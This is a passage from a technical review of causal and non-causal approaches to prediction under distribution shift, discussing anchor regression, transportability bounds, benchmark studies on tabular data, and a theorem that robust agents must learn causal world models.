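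The guarantee fails if the target's own mechanism changes. If a stays at 1 but Y becomes X₁ + U + 2, the causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 5. The full predictor's error rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, because X₂ partly reflects the change in Y and X₁ doesn't. A shift in an unrecorded cause of Y can have the same effect, since U includes all such causes. Using effects of the target, such as X₂, as features can therefore limit the error when the target changes, but it is risky if the effects' own mechanisms may change.

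In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt accept the minimax theorem and ask how realistic its assumptions are, which requires experiments on real data to answer. In their simulations, as in the example above, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new environment only after a strong shift.

### Stable features that are not causes

Some effects of the target may have mechanisms that never change. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with ten binary causes of a binary target, an unstable feature that shares a hidden cause with the target, and a stable effect that copies the target 90% of the time and the unstable feature the rest of the time. The paper reports the error rates of three classifiers in two training environments and a new one.

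| Features the classifier uses | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and the unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The stable effect only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier with the lowest training error did little better than chance in the new environment. The causal classifier's error did not change, but it was wrong five times as often as a classifier that used no causes. This is consistent with the minimax theorem, which allows the mechanism of every effect to change. Here the designer knows that one of those mechanisms will stay the same, and a causal classifier does not use that knowledge.

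Using all the stable features and nothing else isn't always best. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that a subset of the stable features can have a lower worst-case error than the whole set, and gives a condition on the graph under which the whole set is best. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies a set called the stable blanket, which leaves out any effect of the target that interventions alter, and everything downstream of that effect. Predicting from the stable blanket is minimax if the interventions are strong enough. If they are weak, some of the discarded features may still contain a lot of information about the target, as the laboratory reading does when a stays between 0.5 and 2.

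### Anchor regression and bounded shifts

A designer who expects moderate shifts may want a compromise between ordinary least squares and the causal predictor. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposes one. An anchor is a recorded variable that accounts for some of the variation in the training data and that no other variable in the system influences, such as the hospital or experimental batch each case came from.

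Write R = Y − Xᵀb for the error of a linear predictor with coefficients b, and P_A R for the part of the error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. Anchor regression chooses

b_γ = argmin_b E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²]

If the anchor is the hospital, P_A R is the average error at each hospital. The second term therefore penalizes predictions that are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another. With γ = 1, the two terms have equal weight and the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method pushes the average error at every hospital toward zero. In the limit it becomes instrumental variables regression, a standard method for estimating causal effects, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the target only through the features.

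The main theorem is that the quantity in this formula equals the predictor's worst-case error over additive shifts that are in the same directions as the training shifts and up to √γ times as large. Choosing γ = 5 therefore protects against such shifts up to about 2.2 times as large as those in the training data.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has a hidden confounder H:

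- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

The anchor A is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and H and both noise terms have variance one. After training, a fixed shift t replaces A. The errors follow from these equations.

| Shift t | Least squares (coefficient 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (coefficient 1.29) | Causal coefficient (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
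| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the shift, but this error is high because the coefficient ignores the information X contains about H. Least squares has a lower error for shifts of up to 2, and anchor regression for shifts of up to about 3.5.

The theorem requires the system to be linear and its coefficients to stay the same in every environment, so it does not cover the laboratory example, in which the coefficient a changes. It also does not cover shifts in directions absent from the training data. The training data do not determine how large the next shift will be, so the choice of γ is partly a guess.

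Within these limits, anchor regression can be used even when the anchor directly affects the target or the hidden confounder, a case that the minimax theorem for causal predictors excludes. It then protects against further shifts of the same kind, although it can no longer recover the causal coefficients. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden confounder instead of X, and the causal coefficient did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

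Later methods relax some of the requirements. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) covers more general changes in the noise, but its guarantee still assumes a linear system with fixed coefficients, as *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) builds a version of anchor regression from decision trees, which can fit nonlinear relationships, for intensive-care data from several hospitals.

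Protection against a bounded set of shifts does not require a causal model. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that ridge regression, a common method that penalizes large coefficients, is minimax if the features may pick up independent measurement errors of limited size. Each of these methods suits its own set of shifts, so it matters what happens when the designer assumes the wrong set. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that a non-causal minimax predictor can lose its robustness if the actual interventions differ from those its designer planned for. It also proves that the causal predictor is minimax despite hidden confounders if interventions on the features break their link with the confounders or, in linear systems, if interventions can make the features vary without limit in every direction. These results seem to be the best argument for strictly causal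 prediction, because a designer who does not know which features will shift, or by how much, can still rely on it if the target's mechanism does not change.

### Bounds when there is no exact answer

Often the assumptions are too weak to give a single answer but still rule out many others. If nobody knows the ages of New Yorkers in Pearl and Bareinboim's example, the transport formula implies that the recovery rate is between 0.2 and 0.6. If at least half of New Yorkers are old, it is between 0.4 and 0.6. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the available information restricts it to a range narrower than 0 to 1, and gives an algorithm for finding such ranges.

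Jalaldoust and colleagues apply this idea to the error of a classifier. Hidden variables could influence the data in endlessly many ways, and the method has to account for all of them. This is manageable for discrete variables. If Y has one direct cause, X, and both are binary, there are only four ways in which Y can depend on X: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y copies X, or Y is the opposite of X. The hidden variables only determine which of the four applies in each instance, so we can represent them by the probabilities of these four cases. A computer can then search for the probabilities that give the classifier its highest error in the new environment. The model must still reproduce the training data, and any mechanism without an S node must be the same in the new environment as in the source.

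Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this search gives a tight bound, meaning that some environment consistent with the data and the diagram produces an error that large. For larger problems, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks and use the same network in every environment that shares a mechanism. They also use the bound to train classifiers. Their algorithm finds the worst environment for the current classifier, adds data from that environment to the training set, and repeats until the worst-case error stops rising. With enough data, the resulting classifier is minimax.

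They tested this by training classifiers to decide whether a handwritten digit, coloured red or green, was five or higher. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but the selection diagram allowed this relation to change. A classifier trained by ERM had a worst-case error of about 95%, because it relied on colour and the colours could be swapped. A method that searches for invariant predictors had a worst-case error of 65%, which is still worse than guessing. Their algorithm had 25%, the same as a classifier trained on grey images. They point out that the comparison was unequal, because only their algorithm received the diagram.

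How useful a bound is depends on how many mechanisms the designer trusts. Suppose we know that 70% of New Yorkers are old but doubt that old people there respond to the treatment as they do in Los Angeles. The recovery rate in New York could then be anything from 0.06 to 0.76. Hidden confounders also widen bounds, but the bounds can still be useful. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) includes a case in which a hidden confounder prevents us from calculating P\*(y∣x) from the source data, but the data still restrict its value enough for a minimax predictor to be worth using.

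A designer who can assign probabilities to the possible shifts doesn't have to plan for the worst case. They can instead build an agent that updates those probabilities as it acts, though the agent then depends on a prior over shifts. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, prove that this approach preserves the mathematical property that standard planning algorithms rely on.

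### A few examples from the new environment

A few labelled examples from the new environment can replace some of these assumptions. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's *Adapting, Fast and Slow* describes a training environment in which Y is X₁ − X₂, plus a little noise, and a new environment in which Y is X₃ − X₂. All the variables are digits, and the subtraction wraps around at ten. The subtraction mechanism is the same, but one of its inputs has changed. A system given this information can learn subtraction from the old data and predict well in the new environment without any examples from it.

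A system without causal knowledge can train a predictor for every possible choice and order of inputs, with and without the old data, which gives at most 98 predictors. It can then use labelled examples from the new environment to pick the best one. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that its error will be only slightly higher than that of the system with causal knowledge, and that the gap shrinks as the number of examples grows. Causal knowledge therefore helps much more when there are no examples from the new environment than when there are a few hundred.

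In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out when partial causal knowledge is still useful. In their illustration, a model trained on one group of patients must predict skin cancer in another group with different skin tones. The designer knows that skin tone alters one symptom but isn't sure whether it alters another. This leaves two candidate predictors, one based on the causes of the disease and one that also uses the second symptom. Labelled cases from the new group can help the designer choose between them.

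For linear predictors, Kostin and colleagues prove that this works if the candidates' errors in the new environment differ by more than roughly log(k)/n, where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of labelled examples. They also prove that if the difference is much smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit it, even with unlimited data from the old environment. An error gap of 0.01 between two candidates therefore requires roughly a hundred labelled examples, while a gap of 1 may need only a handful. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps. In the laboratory example, the gap between the two predictors is 2.5 when a = −1, so a few cases would probably show that the full predictor was failing. When a is near 0.38, the gap is too small to detect with any reasonable number of cases, but the two predictors are then about equally good.

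## The case for using every predictive feature

By the minimax theorem, the causal predictor is the safest choice when everything except the target's own mechanism may change without limit. Most new environments are less extreme. If a feature's relation to the target changes only a little between hospitals or states, a designer who discards the feature loses accuracy for no benefit. Supporters of using every feature think this is the normal case. They found early support in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which reported that carefully implemented ERM did as well on image benchmarks as the best methods designed for new environments. But the study compared training methods, so it left open whether causal features generalise better than others.

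### Sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 classification tasks, using tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they held back some environments for testing. For example, they trained models to predict high incomes using data from most of the United States, then tested them on New England. They trained models of voter turnout on data from outside the South and tested them on the South.

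They sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner.

| Group | Criterion | Examples from the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, sex, marital status, past smoking |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them | Obesity, diet, exercise, income |
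| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, past strokes |
| Other | No clear causal link | State of residence, survey year |

Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models on these groups of features. The models included ensembles of decision trees, several kinds of neural network, methods designed for robustness and, where a task had enough training environments, methods that search for invariant predictors. They chose each model's settings using only data from the training environments, as a designer with no access to the new environment would have to.

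In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one. The arguably causal features also beat the causal ones in all 16. Both results allow for statistical error, so some of these wins may be ties, but the causal features did not clearly win in any task.

Causal predictors could still have been more stable, if they started from a lower accuracy and lost less of it. Nastl and Hardt measured this with the shift gap, which is the accuracy in the new environment minus the accuracy in the training environments. In seven tasks, the models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models. The causal features had the better shift gap only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave nearly every patient the more common answer. Causal models came close to always giving the more common answer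 in seven of the 16 tasks. A model that ignores its inputs can easily have a small shift gap, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models that used only these features did no better in the training environments than always giving the more common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet in all five tasks, adding the anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but it may be partly because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a predicted probability falls. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1:6, and a risk factor and a symptom each triple them. A patient with only one of the two has odds of 1:2, so a classifier still predicts no disease. A patient with both has odds of 3:2, so the classifier predicts disease,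 which means the symptom can improve accuracy when combined with the risk factor even though it can't on its own.

Sorting features by hand can introduce mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether such mistakes affected their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal ones, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Only one task, predicting whether a student would answer an exercise correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set. Those subsets all left out the skill that the exercise tested, such as rounding. That feature is about as clearly causal as any in the study, so the exception doesn't support using only causal features.

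### Which features made the difference?

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on some of the same datasets, with five random settings of each model. The average accuracies show where the improvement came from.

| Features | Decision trees, training environments | Decision trees, new environment | Neural network, training environments | Neural network, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
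| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

For the decision trees, moving from the causal to the arguably causal features raised accuracy in the new environment by almost seven points, and adding all the other features raised it by another 0.3. For the neural network, those other features raised accuracy in the training environments but slightly lowered it in the new one. Nastl and Hardt similarly found that the shift gaps of the all-features and arguably causal models were indistinguishable in 15 of 16 tasks. The data are strong evidence against using only features whose causal role is beyond doubt, but much weaker evidence for adding features with no plausible causal role.

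The strictly causal sets were also very small. For hospital deaths, the full set had 7,491 features and the causal set had five: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. These are mostly remote causes. Age, for example, affects survival through the state of the heart, lungs and other organs. The minimax theorem requires all of a target's direct causes, so a model with these five features is a poor test of it. Nastl and Hardt agree that their findings don't contradict the theory, but say the findings show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for data like these. They argue that supporters of causal methods have the burden of producing real datasets where the methods succeed. This seems reasonable, because a designer with real data will hardly ever have a complete list of direct causes.

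Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks in which the causal features did worst by comparison. They used Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. Many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, showed the largest changes, while many non-causal features showed hardly any. This shouldn't happen to causal features if the model includes all the direct causes of the target and the target's mechanism is stable. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. On this view, the models with all features won because they had access to more stable features.

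Nastl and Hardt would probably not be surprised, since they note that social scientists rarely expect a causal relationship to hold everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California. The two groups seem to agree that the causal features in these tasks were not stable. They disagree about whether this is a fault in the study or an ordinary fact about the world that causal methods have to handle.

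Nastl and Hardt also suggest a reason why using every feature could be best. Suppose the environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the most likely outcome for each kind of person is the same everywhere. Then the most accurate classifier for one environment is also the most accurate for the others, so the designer should approximate it as well as possible. This is a covariate shift, and adding features can help create one. For example, income may depend on something that varies between states, but once a model has enough detail about a person's job and education, the state may make little further difference.

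### When a hidden confounder shifts

Reddy and colleagues give another explanation, in which there is no stable relation for a causal predictor to find. Let U be a hidden confounder of the features X and the target Y. As Butler and colleagues also noted, a change in the distribution of U can alter every observed relation between X and Y. P(X, Y∣U) stays the same, but nobody can learn it directly without observing U. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps.

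They illustrate the problem with a single feature X and a hidden confounder whose average differs between environments. Within each environment Y rises with X, but a regression on the pooled data finds that Y falls as X rises. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. A version with round numbers is

- X = U + N
- Y = X − 2U + W

where N and W are independent noise with mean zero and variance one. Let U be 0, 3 and 6 in three training environments of equal size, and 9 in the new one. Within any environment, cases with an X one unit higher have a Y one unit higher on average. But the environments with higher values of X have lower values of Y, and this difference dominates the pooled data, which give a slope of about −0.7.

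| Predictor | Average squared error in training | Average squared error in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression on X | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| True effect of X, with the best single constant | 25 | 145 |
| X and the environment's average X | 1 | 1 |

The true causal effect of X gives by far the worst predictions. The pooled slope misestimates that effect, but it predicts better because it captures some of the information X carries about U. The third predictor does much better because U can be worked out from the average of X in an environment, which makes X − 2 × (average X) the best possible prediction there. To use it, a designer needs some inputs from the new environment but no answers.

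Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern in their own simulation. Methods that look for invariant predictors made the same mistake as pooled regression. Giving the regression the average, spread and quantiles of X in each environment restored the upward slope. Adding a proxy, a variable that carries information about U, improved the predictions further. Only a model with access to U itself did better.

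They describe this as learning relations specific to each environment instead of invariant ones, which is slightly misleading. In the example above, the relation between Y, X and the average of X is the same in all four environments. The model has found an invariant relation by including a variable that describes the environment. Like other invariant relations, it can fail. If the new environment used an instrument that added 3 to every reading of X, every prediction would be off by 3.

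Some features with no obvious causal role were useful to Nastl and Hardt's models, perhaps because they are proxies. Nastl and Hardt suggest that state of residence helps to predict hypertension because it reflects people's economic circumstances, and that the choice of hospital helps to predict sepsis because hospitals serve populations with different risks. A list of direct causes would include neither feature. Another way to handle a hidden confounder is to train a separate predictor for each of its values and then work out which predictor applies to a new case. Reddy and colleagues note that an existing method of this kind assumes that the confounder's values in the new environment also occurred in training.

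They support their advice with a formula for mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells us about B. Let φ(X) be the information a model extracts from its inputs, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. Their claim is that when a hidden confounder shifts,

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y∣E) − I(φ(X); Y∣Ŷ)

The first term on the right is how much the extracted features reveal about the target within each environment, and the second is how much of the available information the prediction fails to use. The formula implies that a good model should learn as much as it can about each environment, but it isn't true in general. If U were 0, 30 and 60 in the training environments above, X would reveal which environment a case came from, and so roughly how large Y was. The first term leaves this information out. The simulation is better support for using proxies than the formula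 is.

It is also unclear how large these shifts are in real data. Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift in eight of the benchmark datasets and found all four in each. A shifting confounder would explain that, but so would several mechanisms changing at once. In seven of the datasets, their estimates of concept shift are about 2, which can't be right because a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information. In the food stamps data, their estimates of the other three shifts together imply a concept shift of only about 0.05. If the true figures are that small, Nastl and Hardt's simpler explanation may be enough for many of the tasks.

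### More data and more varied data

If proxies and coverage of many environments help, the obvious strategy is to get more of both. A training set that covers hundreds of hospitals will probably include some that resemble the next hospital where the model is used. One that records more about each case is more likely to contain proxies for variables nobody measured. With more examples, a model can also learn weak but reliable features it would otherwise miss.

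*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that more training data narrowed the gap between an ERM classifier and one that saw only grey images. Both classified handwritten digits whose colour had an unreliable relation to the answer. With 500 training examples, the ERM classifier got 69% right in a new environment and the grey-image classifier got 82%. With 2,000 examples, they got 90% and 93%.

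However, more data from the same environments can't be enough in general. In some versions of this task, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does in the training data. More of this data would strengthen the evidence that colour is the better feature, and an ERM classifier would still fail when the colours were swapped.

The new data have to vary in how the predictive feature relates to the right answer. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports tests on coloured digits in which standard methods did well in environments where colour pointed towards the right answer and badly in one where it pointed away. Adding another training environment where colour pointed towards the right answer left the worst result far below the typical one, while adding one where it pointed away brought the two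 close together.

Real datasets can be large and diverse and still lack the variation that matters. Nastl and Hardt describe a project from the 1990s that used records from 78 hospitals in 23 US states to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A model that used asthma as a sign of low risk would have been accurate in new hospitals with the same policy. But using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, even if its training data had included another 78 such hospitals.

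The most ambitious version of the strategy is to train on much of the web, which makes it harder to say what counts as a new environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the test environment is supposed to be unseen, but that the standard benchmark procedure doesn't properly account for pretraining on other data, which may leak information about the test environment. A benchmark might train a classifier on photographs and test it on sketches, but a web-trained model has already been trained on many sketches. Its good score would support the argument for variety, since varied data is meant to leave fewer environments new. But the score would be little evidence of how the model performs in an environment that is missing from the web. To find that out, researchers would have to remove everything resembling the test data from the training set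 and retrain the model.

Training on web data had also not stopped models from relying on spurious correlations by mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large image-and-text models on a benchmark built around such correlations, and the best model scored 37.9%. Newer models may do better. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often these cases come up in ordinary use, and average accuracy depends on that frequency.

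### The argument from causal confusion

Some critics of scaling argue that even unlimited and perfectly varied data would leave a problem, which they call causal confusion: the model is wrong about which things cause which. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, an online essay that disputes the argument, quotes its main example. A model has to predict whether people will buy ice cream and can see whether they are wearing shorts, but it can't see the weather. On sunny days 90% of the people in shorts buy ice cream, and on other days 25% do. If s is the share of people in shorts whom the model meets on sunny days, then

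P(ice cream∣shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.65s

The right prediction is 77% in a city where s is 0.8 and 38% in a city where s is 0.2. An ERM model trained on equal amounts of data from both cities will predict 57.5% in each, and more data won't correct the error. Including the new environment in the training data doesn't solve this, since the other environments still pull the average away from the right answer. The critics conclude that either the training mix has to match the new environment or the model needs information about which environment it is in.

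This is a hidden-confounder shift like the one Reddy and colleagues describe, with the weather as U. Their remedy applies here, and the essay's main objection is a version of it. A neural network can go beyond the variables in its input and infer that something unseen is making people wear shorts, use sunscreen and buy ice cream at the same time. The critics reply that a model trained on fixed data can generate such hypotheses but can't identify the correct one without environment labels or experiments.

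For prediction, though, the model may not need the correct hypothesis. Suppose its data also show whether people in shorts are wearing sunscreen, which 90% of them do on sunny days and 10% on other days. From the pooled data for the two cities, it learns to predict 83.5% for people with sunscreen and 31.5% for people without. Its average prediction in the less sunny city is now 45%. The correct average is 38%, so one imperfect proxy has cut the error from about 20 points to 7. More proxies would reduce it further, and a model given the weather itself would make no error of this kind. The argument therefore counts against pooling data that contain little information about where each case came from, but not against using every feature, since extra features often solve the problem.

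The critics' argument is stronger when the model's output guides a decision. Shorts help predict ice cream sales, even when the model also uses sunscreen as a feature. But a shopkeeper who handed out free shorts would not sell more ice cream. A causal model could get this right even if it predicted sales poorly. A model trained to predict may fail when someone uses it to choose actions, because the actions break the correlations it learned. The pneumonia model is a real example. None of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks tests for this failure, because they all measure predictions about people the model doesn't affect.

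### Are the benchmarks too mild?

If causal features are useful mainly after large shifts, a benchmark with small shifts will favour using everything. Machlanski and colleagues make this criticism of the evidence from existing datasets. In their simulation, the target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is a causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is the strength of their relation to the target. They trained with s = 1. When s was still 1 in the new environment, the predictor with all features won. When s was −1, so that the relation had reversed, the predictor that used only x won.

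If x and r are independent, and b·r and the noise each have variance one, the full predictor's average squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² and the causal predictor's is 1 + s². The causal predictor is therefore better only if s is below 0.5, which means the non-causal features have lost more than half of their relation to the target. Machlanski and colleagues cite earlier work by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, who discuss a condition of this type called spurious correlation reversal.

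Nastl and Hardt ran their own simulations, which seem to show the opposite. They generated a target with causal, anti-causal and merely correlated features, some of which shared confounders with it. They then shifted one part of the system at a time, by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all features worked best for every kind of shift except one. When only the anti-causal features shifted, using just the causal features worked better once the shift was large enough.

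The two simulations are compatible because they contain different kinds of shift. Nastl and Hardt moved the variables up or down without changing the relations between them, while Machlanski and colleagues reversed a relation. A designer who expects new equipment to add a constant to some readings faces something like the first kind of shift, and one who expects a policy to change which patients receive a drug may face the second.

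Other work suggests that the standard benchmarks cover only part of this range. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the creators of the NICO++ image benchmark measured covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets and found that they covered a narrow range. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* argues that methods that use information about groups in the data do well where a simple misleading feature changes a lot, as in the coloured digits, but are less suited to subtle changes across many features at once, which are typical of the general image benchmarks.

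However, a researcher can't settle the dispute by choosing harsher benchmarks. If a dataset qualifies only when its non-causal relations reverse, causal features will do better on it almost by construction. The answer depends on how often such reversals happen where people use these systems. Nastl and Hardt's tasks provide some evidence on this, because their environments are real regions, schools and patient groups that nobody designed to favour either side. The tasks are less informative about sudden changes of policy or equipment.

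Nastl and Hardt mention one such change themselves. Researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, the models that used the raw records became much less accurate. Models held up surprisingly well if experts had first grouped the different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt say this may support causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. It may also just show that it helps to know when two database columns measure the same thing.

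### Deciding with a few labelled examples

A designer who can collect some labelled cases from the new environment doesn't have to guess whether the shift is mild. Kostin and colleagues work out how many cases this takes and when partial causal knowledge makes the task easier. In their skin cancer example, the severity of the disease Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + U
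- X₃ = Y + U₃ + t
- X₄ = Y + U₄

All the noise terms have variance one. The shift t is zero in the training data and unknown in the new environment, where the causes may shift as well. A predictor trained on all four features gives each symptom a weight of one third, so a shift of t in X₃ moves its predictions by t/3.

| Features the predictor uses | Average squared error in the new environment |
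|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 + t²/9 |

The full predictor is the best of the three if t is below about 1.2, and it beats the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4. Between those values, a designer who compared only the full predictor and the causes alone would choose the full predictor and miss the compromise, which performs better.

Kostin and colleagues' procedure starts with a list of candidate predictors like these, all trained on the old data. It uses half of the new cases to discard any candidate that is clearly worse than a predictor trained on new cases alone. It then uses the other half to combine the surviving candidates into one predictor, discards those too far from the combination, and repeats these two steps until no more are discarded. The first step protects the designer from old data that turn out to be harmful.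 If no candidate survives it, the procedure uses the predictor trained on new cases.

The procedure succeeds if the best candidate beats its rivals in the new environment by a large enough margin. For two candidates and a hundred new cases, that margin is very roughly 0.01. By comparison, the general guarantee for choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases requires a margin of about 0.1.

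Causal knowledge can't reliably help if the margin is too small for the number of cases. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm, there are then situations where it has some fixed chance of doing worse than the best possible linear predictor for the new environment by at least an eighth of the margin. This is true whether the algorithm picks one candidate or blends them.

In the skin cancer example, the margin between the full predictor and the one with the stable symptom is about 0.02 when t is 1.3, so a designer may need around fifty cases to tell them apart. When t is 3, the margin is 0.83 and a few cases should be enough. But a large shift doesn't help a designer choose between the two predictors whose errors never change, because the margin between them is 0.5 whatever the value of t.

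Kostin and colleagues' simulations had the same pattern. With four or eight new cases, the procedure chose the full predictor after small shifts and the one with the stable symptom after large ones. It had the most difficulty after medium shifts, especially with only four cases and a long list of candidates. Causal knowledge helped there by shortening the list. A designer who knew which symptom was stable had to compare only two candidates instead of 16.

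The theory covers only linear predictors. The minimum number of new cases grows slightly faster than the number of features, so it would be large for something like the hospital data, which has 7,491 features. Causal knowledge may also be unavailable. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, hidden variables affected so many of the genes that a standard invariance test rejected every set of features. They had to use all 512 possible sets as candidates, so anything the procedure gained there came from the new cases and not from causal knowledge.

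## The case that robust agents must learn causal models

The third position is that a system that copes with enough different shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever method its designers used to train it. Designers would then have less choice than both sides of the dispute over features assume, since both treat causal knowledge as something designers can add or leave out.

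Slides by the research group Causal Incentives (2024) list three reasons to doubt that robust agents must learn causal models: such models are hard to learn, they seem more powerful than an agent needs, and the best systems do without explicit ones. Transportability theory doesn't settle the question, because it shows which causal knowledge a learner needs only when all the learner's assumptions take the form of a causal graph. A neural network has many other biases that might help it cope with a distribution shift. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, therefore looked for a proof that assumes nothing about how an agent works or learns.

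### What the theorem requires

The theorem is about an agent that sees some or none of the variables in its environment and then makes a single decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Classification fits this description, with the predicted label as the decision and a utility that is higher when the loss is lower. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable.

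Richens and Everitt represent distribution shifts as local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that refers only to that variable's own value. Fixing a thermostat at 20 degrees is a local intervention, and so is adding two degrees to its reading. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random. The agent knows the possible interventions and their probabilities but not which one was applied, and it gets no practice in the new environment.

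The theorem has three main conditions:

- The decision does not affect any environment variable that matters to the utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment variables.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. These include interventions on variables it cannot see, and changes that hide some of its usual inputs.

If δ is zero, the agent's decisions across all these mixtures determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximate version. This holds for almost all environments, in the same sense as in the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions include environments where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average, so an agent that maximizes only the average can ignore that variable.

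Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to compute decisions with low regret for all such shifts, and for any other utility function over the same variables.

The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already been treated. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, and the doctor cannot learn its effects by making random decisions and watching what happens. To judge each patient's risk well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI system that did equally well across many such wards would need the same knowledge.

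### Reading a model off an agent's decisions

The proof describes an observer who recovers the causal model by questioning the agent. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) illustrates this with a small example of two variables, which we can picture as a switch and an unreliable lamp. The lamp is off 70% of the time when the switch is down and 10% of the time when the switch is up. The agent can see neither the switch nor the lamp. It bets on whether the lamp is on or off, and scores one point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. The observer knows these rules but not the percentages, or even whether the switch affects the lamp.

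The observer first announces that someone will hold the switch down. The agent bets on "off", which wins 70% of the time. Next, the observer looks for a change that would make the other bet better, and forcing the lamp on will do. The observer then mixes the two. With probability q someone will hold the switch down, and otherwise someone will force the lamp on. The agent's expected scores are

- for "off": 0.7q
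- for "on": 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

The two bets score equally when q is 5/7, or about 0.71. A perfect agent bets on "on" below that value and on "off" above it. The observer can find the switching point by asking for bets at many random values of q and finding the share that are "on". If p is the unknown probability that the lamp is off, the two scores are pq and 1 − pq, so the switching point is 1/(2p). A switching point of 5/7 means that p is 0.7.

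The observer then repeats the test with the switch held up, this time mixing in a forced "off". The agent changes its bet at 5/9, so the lamp is on 90% of the time when the switch is up. Since holding the switch in a different position changes the lamp's probabilities, the switch must be a cause of the lamp.

With these two numbers, the observer can work out how often the switch is down when nobody touches it. Suppose it is down half the time. The lamp is then off 40% of the time, which the observer can discover by mixing "leave everything alone" with a forced "off". From that 40%, the observer can infer that the switch is down half the time, which completes the model.

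A single bet shows only which outcome is more likely. Varying the mixing probability until the agent switches its bet shows how much more likely that outcome is.

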